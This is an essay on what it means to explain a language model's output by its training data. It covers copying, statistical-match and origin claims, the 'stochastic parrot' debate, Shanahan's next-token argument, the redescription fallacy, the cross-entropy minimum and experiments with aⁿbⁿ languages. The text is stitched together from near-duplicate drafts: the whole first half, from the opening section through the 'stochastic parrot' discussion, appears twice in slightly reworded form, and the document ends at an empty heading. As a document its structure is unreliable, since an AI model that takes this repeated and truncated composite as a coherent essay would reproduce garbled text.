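# Explaining a language model's output by its training data: what the explanation settles and what it leaves open

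## What the explanation claims and what people conclude from it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. Developers first train the model on a corpus, a very large body of text that includes web pages, books, encyclopedias, academic articles and computer code. So when a chatbot writes something clever, offensive or false, people can explain it by saying that the training data made that output likely. They give this explanation in disputes over copyright, bias and whether chatbots understand anything, and they usually draw a conclusion from it, often that the model only repeats what people have already written. Whether such a conclusion follows depends on what the explanation means, and people can mean quite different things by it.

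### How a language model produces text

A language model processes and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-4's software, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The tokens the model is given at each step are its context. From the context, the model computes a next-token distribution, which is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software outside the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, and repeats this for each token of the reply. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different replies, so explaining one reply is not quite the same as explaining the model's tendency to give replies like it.

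The model gets from the context to the distribution through a long calculation. Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that compute, for each token, how much weight to give each earlier one. The calculation for the word "it" can therefore draw on the noun that "it" stands for. The details depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has roughly ten billion to a trillion of them. They start out random, and the model's first predictions are no better than chance. During pretraining, the developers run the model on passages from the corpus, compare its prediction at each point with the token that comes next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough of this, the model gives a high probability to "mat" after "The cat is on the", and predicts about as well across most of the corpus.

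Pretraining produces a model that continues text, whether or not the continuation is true, useful or polite. Developers therefore add post-training, which uses examples or rewards to shape the model's behaviour. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank different responses to the same prompt. The developers use those rankings to train a second model to score responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

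A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but its output can still adapt to what is in the context. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a prompt that contains "brink, brank -> brunk", then "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", then "crick, crack ->" with nothing after the arrow. The likely continuation is "cruck". Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting when the prompt holds a handful of worked examples. It slightly complicates explaining outputs by training data, because the pattern that produced "cruck" was in the prompt, while the training data contributed the ability to use a prompt like that.

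### Three claims

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes two hours and thirty-five minutes, and asks when they will arrive. The chatbot correctly answers 12:15. A friend reading along says that this is just the training data.

The friend may be making the copying claim, which is that the answer, or something close to it, was in the corpus and the model is reproducing it. This is the most specific thing the friend could mean and the easiest to check, at least for someone who can search the corpus. The claim is sometimes true. Millière and Buckner point to the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, which documents GPT-4 reproducing long passages of newspaper text word for word.

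Or the friend may mean that the model's probabilities follow from measurable frequencies in the training data, so that "12:15" gets a high probability because it often follows text of this kind. This statistical-match claim doesn't require the whole exchange to be in the corpus. The exact wording of the question has very likely never occurred before, in which case it has no empirical next-token distribution (the proportions in which each token follows a given context in the corpus). The friend then has to say which shorter or similar contexts to count and how to combine the counts before "it's the statistics" can be tested.

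The weakest reading, the origin claim, is that the model tends to get such questions right because of the data its developers trained it on. In a broad sense this is nearly always true. The parameters began as random numbers, and a model with random parameters can't do clock arithmetic or anything else. The network's design and the training procedure matter too, but they would have produced nothing without data. However, this broad claim is equally true of the model's wrong answers, poems and apologies, so it explains little about any of them. It becomes informative when someone names the specific data and says how the model would have behaved without them.

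People switch between the origin claim and the copying claim. They defend the origin claim, which is hard to deny, and then draw a conclusion that only the copying claim would support, such as that the model could not have handled a journey nobody had written about.

### Three questions

An explanation of the 12:15 answer might address any of three questions: where the tendency came from, how the model computes the answer, and what the model will do with an input that was not in its training data.

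Suppose we knew that the corpus held many thousands of timetables and school exercises on adding times, and that a model trained without them fails at the task. That would fully explain where the tendency came from, but not how the model works out that a train leaving at 9:40 and taking two hours and thirty-five minutes arrives at 12:15. The model might have stored associations between common departure times, durations and arrivals, or it might add forty and thirty-five, get seventy-five, and carry an hour. Both methods give the right answer here, and both could have been learned from the same timetables. They can give different answers for less common journeys. For a departure at 17:52 and a journey of three hours and nineteen minutes, the carrying method gives 21:11, while the stored associations may give nothing sensible if few such journeys were in the data. In a story about a planet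 whose hours have fifty minutes, the 9:40 train arrives at 12:25, and even a model that carries will get this wrong if its procedure always uses sixty-minute hours.

Conversely, a researcher who found the carrying step inside the model would not know whether it came from timetables, school exercises or post-training on mathematics problems. A long record of correct answers on unfamiliar times is a decent reason to expect more correct answers, but it doesn't show that the model carries, because a stored table could give the same answers. A table covering every minute of the day and every journey shorter than 24 hours would need only about two million entries, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks memorised millions of data points with random labels, where there was no rule to find.

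The questions are still related. If a model reproduces the next hundred words of a page in its corpus, retrieval is a very good guess about how it produced them. But whoever draws that conclusion has to support it.

Biologists have long drawn a similar distinction. Ernst Mayr, in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. Mayr's proximate causes were shortening days and a sudden drop in temperature, which acted on the bird's physiology. The ultimate causes lay in the history of the species. Warblers eat insects, would starve in a northern winter, and have evolved to respond to such cues. Mayr thought many heated arguments in biology arose because one side named a proximate cause and the other an ultimate one, as if they had to choose. Niko Tinbergen, in *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963), separated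 four questions about a behaviour: what controls it, how it helps the animal survive, how it develops in the individual and how it evolved. Training looks more like development than evolution here, since one set of parameters changes over one history. Neither paper includes a separate question about what the animal would do in surroundings that it and its ancestors never met, though the equivalent question about a language model is often the one that matters to its users.

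David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) makes a different distinction, between three levels at which a device's operation can be described. The top level is what the device computes and why, the next is the representation and algorithm it uses, and the lowest is the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds, and addition is the right operation because of how shops charge people. One register may use decimal digits with carrying and another may use binary, but both display the same total. "Next-token prediction" is a description at the top level. It specifies the task but not the algorithm, just as "it adds" does for the register.

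### From text without meaning to a model without meaning

The best-known argument from training data to a conclusion about the model is in Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about harms, such as prejudice absorbed from the web and fluent text for which nobody is accountable, and the argument about the models takes up a few paragraphs. The paper treats a language as a pairing of forms (sounds or written marks) with meanings, and argues that the training data contain only the forms. People who talk to each other also intend to communicate something and keep track of what the listener knows, whereas the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". The paper concludes that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, and that readers supply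 the coherence they find in it. It describes the model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, based on how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning.

People often mistake the "stochastic parrot" claim for the claim that a model copies its training text. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the linguist Emily Bender discussed the phrase with education researchers. When one of them suggested that the parrot was producing something novel all the time, she replied that "stochastic" means just this, that the system parrots things back "but not verbatim". A new sentence is therefore not a counterexample. She also said that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is the better source for the metaphor. She and her co-authors had felt unsure about this part of the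 original paper in late 2020, when most people used language models as components of transcription or translation systems and did not yet generate text with them.

The conclusion has several parts, and some could be true while others are false. The claim that the model works by stitching doesn't follow from the fact that its training data were only form, because a model trained on form may still learn calculations that deal in more than form. A timetable, for example, is only marks on a page, but a model that learns to predict timetables may end up adding minutes and carrying hours, because this predicts the marks better than stitching does. We can't tell from the character of the data whether a given model does this. The 2021 paper also had some experimental support, from tests in which researchers removed accidental cues from the questions and so showed how far language systems relied on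 them. Such tests are the right kind of evidence, but these concerned the systems of the time, such as Google's BERT, and their results don't carry over to later models without new tests.

The part about readers is much better supported. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) retells the story of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules that swapped pronouns and turned statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary nonetheless asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. People reflexively imagine a mind behind fluent text, so their impression that one exists is weak evidence that it does. The complaint about accountability doesn't depend on what happens inside the model either.

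A defender of the parrot argument may reply to the timetable case that meaning consists in links to the world and to other speakers, and that no calculation over marks amounts to such links, however good its results. This protects the conclusion by making it follow from the definition of "meaning". But the conclusion then no longer implies anything about which questions the model will get wrong, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the 21:11 answer.

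Bender has not softened her view. In the encyclopedia article she writes that today's chatbots are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form", just as ELIZA was. In the interview she said that when the output corresponds to something true, this is by chance. That seems to me too strong even on her own premises, because a corpus full of true statements makes true continuations likely. She can fairly say, however, that predicting the next token does not reward truth as such.

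## What the explanation claims and what people conclude from it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. Developers first train the model on a corpus, a very large body of text that includes web pages, books, encyclopedias, academic articles and computer code. So when a chatbot writes something clever, offensive or false, people can explain it by saying that the training data made that output likely. They give this explanation in disputes over copyright, bias and whether chatbots understand anything, and they usually draw a conclusion from it, often that the model only repeats what people have already written. The explanation can mean quite different things, and whether the conclusion follows depends on which one they mean.

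### How a language model produces text

A model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-4's software, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. Software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different replies, so explaining one reply is not quite the same as explaining the model's tendency to give replies like it.

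The model computes the distribution from the context in a long calculation. Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that computes, for each token, how much weight to give to each earlier one, so the calculation for the word "it" can draw on the noun that "it" stands for. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has somewhere between ten billion and a trillion of them. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are no better than chance. During pretraining, the developers run the model on passages from the corpus, compare its prediction at each point with the token that comes next, and use an algorithm to adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough of this, the model might give a high probability to "mat" after "The cat is on the".

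A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, whether or not the continuation is true, useful or polite. Developers therefore add post-training, which uses examples or rewards to shape the model's behaviour. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank different responses to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to score responses in line with those rankings, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

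After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the output can still adapt to what is in the context. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives a prompt that reads "brink, brank -> brunk", then "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", and ends with "crick, crack ->". The likely continuation is "cruck". Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting when the prompt contains a handful of worked examples. It slightly complicates explaining outputs by training data, because the pattern behind "cruck" was in the prompt. The training data contributed the ability to use such a prompt.

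### Three claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when they will arrive if their train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes two hours and thirty-five minutes. The chatbot correctly answers 12:15. A friend reading along says this is just the training data.

The friend may mean that the answer, or something close to it, was in the corpus and the model is reproducing it. This copying claim is the most specific reading and the easiest to check, at least for someone who can search the corpus. It is sometimes true. Millière and Buckner point to lawsuits against OpenAI, notably the one from the *New York Times*, which document models like GPT-4 reproducing substantial portions of copyrighted text word for word.

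Or the friend may be making the statistical-match claim, that the model's probabilities follow from measurable frequencies in the training data. On this view, "12:15" gets a high probability because it often follows text of this kind. The whole exchange doesn't need to be in the corpus, but there must be something in it to count. The exact wording of the question has very likely never occurred before. If so, the corpus supplies no empirical next-token distribution (the proportions in which each token follows a given context) for it. The friend then has to say which shorter or similar contexts to count and how to combine the counts, because without those details "it's the statistics" is too vague to test.

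The weakest reading is the origin claim, which is that the model tends to get such questions right because of the data its developers trained it on. In a broad sense this is nearly always true. The parameters began as random numbers, and a model with random parameters can't do clock arithmetic or anything else. The network's design and the training procedure matter too, but they would have produced nothing without data. However, the broad claim is equally true of the model's wrong answers, its poems and its apologies, so it explains little about any of them. It becomes informative when someone names the data and says how the model would have behaved without them.

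Some people defend the origin claim, which is hard to deny, and then draw a conclusion that only the copying claim would support, such as that the model could not have handled a journey nobody had written about.

### Three questions

An explanation of the 12:15 answer might address any of three questions: where the tendency came from, how the model computes the answer, and what the model will do with an input that was not in its training data.

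Even a complete answer about where the tendency came from leaves open how the model works out that a train leaving at 9:40 on a journey of two hours and thirty-five minutes arrives at 12:15. The answer might be that the corpus held many thousands of timetables and school exercises on adding times, and that a model trained without them fails at the task. The model might have stored associations between common departure times, durations and arrivals, or it might add forty and thirty-five, get seventy-five, and carry an hour. Both methods give the right answer here, and both could have come from the same timetables, but they can give different answers in less familiar cases. For a departure at 17:52 and a journey of three hours and nineteen minutes, the carrying method gives 21:11, while the stored associations may give nothing sensible if the data contained few such journeys. In a story about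 a planet whose hours have fifty minutes, the 9:40 train arrives at 12:25, and even a model that carries will get this wrong if it always carries at sixty.

Likewise, finding the carrying step inside the model would not show whether it came from timetables, school exercises or post-training on mathematics problems. A long record of correct answers on unfamiliar times is a decent reason to expect more correct answers, but it doesn't show that the model carries. A memorised table covering every minute of the day and every journey shorter than 24 hours would need only about two million entries, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks memorised millions of data points with random labels.

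The questions are still related. If a model reproduces the next hundred words of a page that is in its corpus, retrieval is a very good guess about how it produced them, but anyone who draws that inference has to support it.

Biologists have long drawn a similar distinction. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were shortening days and a sudden drop in temperature, which acted on the bird's physiology. The ultimate causes lay in the history of the species. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, so they have evolved to respond to such cues. Mayr thought that many heated arguments in biology arose because one side named a proximate cause and the other an ultimate one, though both could be right. In *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963), Niko Tinbergen separated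 four questions about a behaviour: what controls it, how it helps the animal survive, how it develops in the individual and how it evolved. Training looks more like development than evolution, since one set of parameters changes over one history. Neither author lists as a separate question what the animal would do in surroundings that it and its ancestors never met, but the same question about a model is often the one that matters to people who use it.

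David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which a device's operation can be described: what it computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. One of his examples is a cash register. It adds, and addition is the right operation because of how shops charge people. One register may use decimal digits with carrying and another may use binary, but both display the same total. "Next-token prediction" describes a language model at the first of these levels. It describes the task without specifying the algorithm, as "it adds" does for the register.

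### From text without meaning to a model without meaning

The best-known argument that draws a conclusion about a language model from its training data is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Much of the paper is about harms, such as prejudice absorbed from the web and fluent text for which nobody is accountable, and the argument about the models takes up a few paragraphs. Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms (sounds or written marks) with meanings, and that the training data contain only the forms. They add that people who talk to each other intend to communicate something and keep track of what the listener knows, whereas the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Bender and colleagues conclude that text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of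 the reader's mind, and that readers supply the coherence they find in it. They describe the model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely the forms are to combine and without reference to meaning.

A "stochastic parrot" can produce new sentences, though people often take the phrase to mean that a language model copies its training text. The linguist Emily Bender discussed the phrase with education researchers in an interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). When one of them suggested that the parrot might be producing something novel all the time, she replied that this is what "stochastic" means: the system parrots things back, "but not verbatim", so a new sentence is not a counterexample. She also said that the better source for the metaphor is the verb "to parrot",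 to repeat without understanding, and that she and her co-authors had felt unsure about this part of their paper. They wrote it in late 2020, when most people used language models as components of systems for tasks like transcription or translation, and few generated text with them.

The conclusion has several parts, and some could be true while others are false. The part about how the model works, the stitching, rests on an invalid inference that because the data were only form, the computation deals only in form. A timetable is also only marks on a page, but a model that learns to predict timetables may end up adding minutes and carrying hours, because this predicts the marks better than stitching does. The character of the data can't settle whether a given model does this. The 2021 paper also had some experimental support, which is the right kind of evidence, from tests in which researchers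 removed accidental cues from the questions and so exposed how far language systems relied on them. Those tests concerned the systems of the time, such as Google's BERT, and the findings can't be extended to later models without new tests.

The claim about readers is much better supported. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) describes ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules that swapped pronouns and turned statements into questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. People reflexively assume there is a mind behind fluent text, so their impression of one is weak evidence that it exists. The complaint about accountability also remains valid, whatever goes on inside the model.

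A defender of the parrot argument may reply to the timetable case that meaning consists in links to the world and to other speakers, and that no calculation over marks amounts to such links, however good its results. This protects the conclusion, but only because of how the defender uses the word "meaning". The conclusion no longer implies anything about which questions the model will get wrong, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the 21:11 answer.

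Bender has not softened her view. In the encyclopedia article she writes that today's chatbots are at a fundamental level "only manipulating linguistic form", as ELIZA was. In the interview she said that output corresponds to something true only by chance. That is too strong even on her own premises, because a corpus with many true statements makes true continuations likely. She can fairly say that training on next-token prediction does not reward truth as such.

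In a footnote to the article, Bender is suspicious of companies that call the source of their models' capabilities mysterious, and she asks for a theory of how such a system produces the expected outputs at better than chance. This is a reasonable request for an account of how the model computes. She then suggests that the system is not reasoning but modelling the distribution of word forms, which the people testing it interpret as reasoning. As stated, these two descriptions do not exclude each other, since carrying the hour is one way to model the distribution of word forms in a timetable. Her co-author Timnit Gebru emphasizes a different issue in an interview with the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She argues that companies must not use "loss of control" over a model to escape responsibility, and one can agree with that whether or not one thinks language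 models are stochastic parrots.

Some critics object that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is out of date. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a magazine article, describes next-token training on internet text as one stage among others and holds that the phrase fits a model that has been through only that stage. The objection is fair against anyone who treats a chatbot's output as the statistics of the internet, but it is less of a problem for Bender. Post-training reaches the model as more text and as scores, so someone who thinks that form can't yield meaning has little reason to think that post-training adds any.

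### From next-token prediction to "just" next-token prediction

A related argument, made by Shanahan in 2022, starts from the task the model performs. When a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", he wrote, the user is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the public corpus. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is after "Twinkle twinkle". Predicting "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is therefore different from knowing where Burundi is. On his view, a system can have beliefs only if it can check them against the world and revise them, and a function that only maps contexts to probabilities cannot check anything.

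Some readers took this as a debunking of language models. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading. He wished he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. His claims were about when the word "belief" is apt. It is least apt for the bare model, which does nothing until someone builds a system around it. It becomes progressively more apt for a chatbot, a system that also takes in images, one that can fetch web pages or run code, and a robot, which can go and check whether a pot is full when a simple chatbot cannot.

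This argument still holds for anyone who accepts his account of when the word "belief" properly applies. But it is about words and whole systems, so we learn little from it about the model's calculation. In one sentence of the 2022 paper, he goes further and claims that a model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot be sensitive to the truth of what it predicts. He may well be right about facts about Rwanda, since a bare model has no way to check them against the world. It is less clear that he is right about arithmetic and logic, and later in the paper he allows that reverse engineering might reveal a mechanism whose steps are faithful to logic.

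The phrase "the statistical distribution" can also shift in meaning. One can count how often each continuation of "Twinkle twinkle" appears in the corpus, but the "cruck" prompt presumably didn't appear there at all before Shanahan published it. He is explicit that models do not cut and paste, and that the distribution they represent is "unimaginably complex". But then the distribution is no longer a record of the corpus. It is either a conjecture about what people would have written or just the model's own output probabilities, in which case explaining an output by its likelihood is circular. His treatment of post-training has the same problem. In his example, half the public adores a politician called "Boris Frump" and half despises him. A pretrained model may call him something glowing or something crude, while a model trained on the ratings of people told to prefer neutral answers calls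 him "a well-known politician". Shanahan proposes to regard the second model as a plain model trained on a larger corpus, with enough extra text by raters to outweigh the rest. This is fine as a thought experiment, but nobody can count words in a corpus that doesn't exist. He concludes that the nature of the final product matters more than the process that made it, which is quite different from saying "it is just the training data".

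Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, took Shanahan's earlier paper as a statement of the "just" view and replied with two arguments. They begin by asking why nobody says that a model is just a number cruncher, although all it does is arithmetic. They answer that a thing's function depends on what people designed and optimised it to do, and developers optimise the arithmetic for predicting tokens. But functions can change. Play-Doh started as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the maker began adding colours and moulds. WD-40 is still, in their view, a product for displacing water, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because there is little sign that the maker reworked it for that use. Post-training changes the function of language models as the maker's changes did for Play-Doh, since developers rework the models to answer questions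 and give advice.

This argument works, but only to a point. By the same reasoning, the WD-40 comparison still applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Function in this sense also depends on design history, so the argument improves the account of where the behaviour came from but leaves open how the model computes anything.

Their other argument is that describing a system only as a token predictor leaves some things unexplained. If developers train one system to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both systems predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball system is good on the no-hitters of the 1970s and poor on whisking eggs. This is a good objection to next-token prediction as a complete explanation, but it doesn't count against explaining outputs by training data, because the obvious reason for the difference is that one system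 was trained on baseball and the other on baking.

The three philosophers then compare the "just" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, in which selection acts only on genes. Critics of that view replied that genes work only within genomes and organisms, and that an account of copying alone leaves out how these are organised. The philosophers argue that an account of token-by-token assembly likewise leaves out the network of associations among tokens that makes whole paragraphs coherent. They may be right, but most of their evidence is that transformers draw on many earlier tokens at once, which shows what information the calculation can use, not what structure the model has learned. They also briefly mention work at the AI company Anthropic that found clusters of concepts inside a model, which is closer to the evidence they need.

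Grzankowski and colleagues also usefully point out that "next-token predictor" and "stochastic parrot" are different claims about a model. A mechanism that predicts words could in principle use meanings to do it, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting any words. Whether an output does damage depends on what it is and what people connect it to, so Grzankowski and colleagues are less convincing when they write that, if models were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might pose an existential threat or how to blame them for biased output. Bender and her co-authors had at least as low an opinion of the models and derived a long list of harms from it.

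### What a lower-level description can rule out

Millière and Buckner call the error behind the word "just" the Redescription Fallacy. It is the argument that a system cannot have some capacity because one can explain its operations in less abstract, more deflationary terms, such as statistics, linear algebra, or next-token prediction. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of neurons firing. The inference is valid only with evidence that a system of the kind described cannot have the capacity.

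The friend who reasons that the chatbot predicts tokens and therefore did no arithmetic has committed the fallacy. It is less clear that the better-known sceptics have, because they rely on further premises. Bender holds that a system with access only to form has no access to meaning, and Shanahan that belief requires a way of checking things against the world. One can reject those premises, but pointing out the fallacy doesn't answer them. Nor does it show that a model has the capacity in question, since a system that predicts tokens could have it or lack it.

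A person can consistently accept the lower-level description and reject the debunking conclusion. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language model as a generative model of the statistical distribution of tokens, and in the same section calls current models "surely more than" stochastic parrots. It still finds little reason to take seriously what the models say about their own consciousness.

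Millière and Buckner adopt the most extreme form of the sceptical reading as their null hypothesis. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose makers had stored in advance a good reply to anything a judge might ask. It would converse as well as an adult human, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Blockhead is the copying claim applied to everything a system says. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are more than this, because they can blend patterns from their training data into new outputs as well as repeat long stretches of it. They add that a model's architecture, training objective, size and training data are often not enough to determine what it can do, so researchers have to study how the trained model behaves and what happens inside it. Studying behaviour alone isn't enough, because Blockhead would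 behave as if it were intelligent. Researchers also need to know what was in the training data, because whether a model retrieved an answer depends in part on whether the answer was there to retrieve. Outside researchers could not check this for GPT-4, because OpenAI had not published the details of its training data.

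## What the training objective fixes and what it leaves open

The statistical-match claim is correct for an idealised model in any context that the corpus contains. Developers pretrain a language model by minimising a loss, and for an idealised model the probabilities that minimise it are exactly the proportions found in the corpus. This calculation has no result for contexts missing from the corpus, which include most of what people type into a chatbot.

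### The loss and its minimum

The quantity is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the corpus the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss at that position is minus the logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and 0.01 costs 4.6. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to reduce the average:

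loss = average over the corpus of −log p(next token | context)

Suppose a small corpus contains "the cat sat on the" 10 times, with "mat" coming next 7 times and "sofa" 3 times. If the model gives "mat" probability q and "sofa" the rest, its average loss at these ten positions is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The slope of this is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which means q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.76 for a model that gives "mat" 0.9. The same calculation works for any number of continuations, and the general solution is

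p(token | context) = count(context + token) / count(context)

The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities for each context match the proportions in the corpus, which are called the empirical next-token distribution. This result assumes a model that can represent any function, because such a model can set its probabilities for each context separately, so that changing its predictions about cats need not change its predictions about dogs. Even then, the loss doesn't fall to zero, because the corpus continues some contexts in more than one way. Any other model's loss exceeds the minimum by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus proportions, weighting each context by how often it occurs.

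Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, describes a model at this minimum as a fully memorised model of the data. Strings of 20 or more tokens seldom recur in a corpus except inside a longer duplicate, so for nearly all contexts of that length the count ratio gives probability 1 to the only continuation in the corpus. The models Izzo studied process passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and at most about 1% of the contexts in such a passage are shorter than 20 tokens. Such a model would therefore reproduce most of its corpus and have no defined prediction for a page that differed from the original by one early word.

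Real models can't represent every function, and training may not find the best function that they can represent. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) separates these two issues. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over whole texts, including carefully planned ones, is a product of next-token probabilities, so the format of next-token prediction doesn't exclude planning. But training may still fail to produce a good next-token predictor. In the paper's test task, each graph has several paths leading out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections and names the goal, and the model has to write out the path from the center to the goal. During training, the model is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts each later one, so it can get nearly every step right by looking up what the last point connects to. Only the first step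 requires working out which path ends at the goal, and once the model has learned this lookup, very little training signal remains for learning that. Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, both failed on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on. The training data contained everything needed for the task, so missing data doesn't explain the failure.

### Contexts the corpus does not contain

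The small corpus doesn't contain "the otter sat on the", so the count ratio for that context is 0/0. The training loss has no term for this context either, so a model can predict anything after it without changing the loss.

The obvious remedy is to use a shorter context that does occur. One rule is to drop words from the left until something matches. If only cats sit on things in this corpus, "sat on the" occurs 10 times, and this rule gives "mat" a probability of 0.7 for the otter. But one could just as reasonably keep the animal and drop the verb. If otters sleep, lie or stand "on the" something 5 times in the corpus, 4 times on the riverbank and once on a rock, this second rule gives "riverbank" 0.8 and "mat" 0. One could also average the two predictions, but would then have to choose weights.

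Both rules use only counts, and both match the corpus wherever the full context occurs, so both reach the minimum training loss. They differ in whether they treat an unfamiliar sentence about an otter as more like other sentences about sitting or other sentences about otters, and the counts don't determine which it should be. Izzo leaves unseen contexts out of his comparison of models with counts because a distribution supplied by a fallback rule lacks the same direct connection to the loss. The rule for which contexts are alike may therefore explain much of a new output.

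To help choose between the rules, developers can test both on new text from the same source. If otters appear on riverbanks in that text, the second rule gets a lower test loss. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) states a more general result of this kind and its conditions. Given enough data, a flexible enough model and optimisation that works, the model's predictions converge to the true conditional distribution of the source. This result covers otters if people write about them, but not contexts that the source never produces or produces so rarely that they hardly affect the average loss.

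### Equal loss, different behaviour

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) argues that language models are not identifiable in general. KL divergence weights each context by its probability, so a context with probability zero has no weight. Two models can therefore match the source perfectly and have the same test loss but continue such a context in completely different ways, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

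They demonstrated this with a small artificial language whose sentences are a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, usually written aⁿbⁿ. Its two rules are that the numbers of a's and b's must match and that no a may come after a b. They trained a small transformer on every sentence of up to 256 letters, then gave it prompts of eight letters. Only five of the 256 possible prompts can begin a sentence of the language. The others, such as abbbabbb, have probability zero in the training distribution, and no continuation can make them valid. But the model can still follow the first rule, for example by adding four a's to abbbabbb.

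Averaged over 20 training runs with different random seeds, the model kept that rule on 43.7% of the broken prompts, compared with zero for an untrained network. The researchers then trained two comparison models with an extra loss on continuations of broken prompts. One learned from continuations with unequal numbers of a's and b's, and the other from continuations that made the numbers equal.

| Model | Loss on normal sentences | Broken prompts where the numbers match |
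|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0215 | 43.7% (34% to 63% across runs) |
| Extra examples that break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra examples that keep the rule | 0.0199 | 83% (63% to 100% across runs) |

It would be hard to tell the models apart from their losses alone. But the experiment is a less clean test of the training-data explanation, because the comparison models had different training data. Their additional examples account for the 0% and the 83%. The ordinary model is harder to explain this way. Its data contained no broken prompts, yet it kept the rule far more often than an untrained network did, and its rate varied from about a third to nearly two thirds across runs on the same sentences. Reizinger and colleagues attribute its success to inductive bias, which is whatever in the architecture, initial weights or training procedure leads a model to fit its data in one way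 rather than another that fits equally well.

A follow-up, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), supports them by comparing several architectures trained on the same language, aⁿbⁿ. Four of them learned to complete normal prompts perfectly. On broken prompts, Mamba kept the numbers of a's and b's equal 30% of the time, an LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) 38%, a newer version of the LSTM 44% and the transformer 66%. The transformer had a slightly higher loss than the other three, 0.022 against 0.019. These figures are the best reached during each run, so the 66% isn't comparable with the earlier 43.7%, and with five runs per network the differences among the lower three could be noise.

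The transformer does not have a general advantage. In another of the six languages, each string consists of some b's followed by an even number of a's. The LSTM kept the number of a's even on every broken prompt, while the transformer did so on only 7% of them. But the transformer also failed on most of the normal prompts in that language, even though its loss was 0.039 and the LSTM's was 0.037. Models with similar losses can therefore behave very differently, even on familiar input.

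### Learning from a prompt as inference

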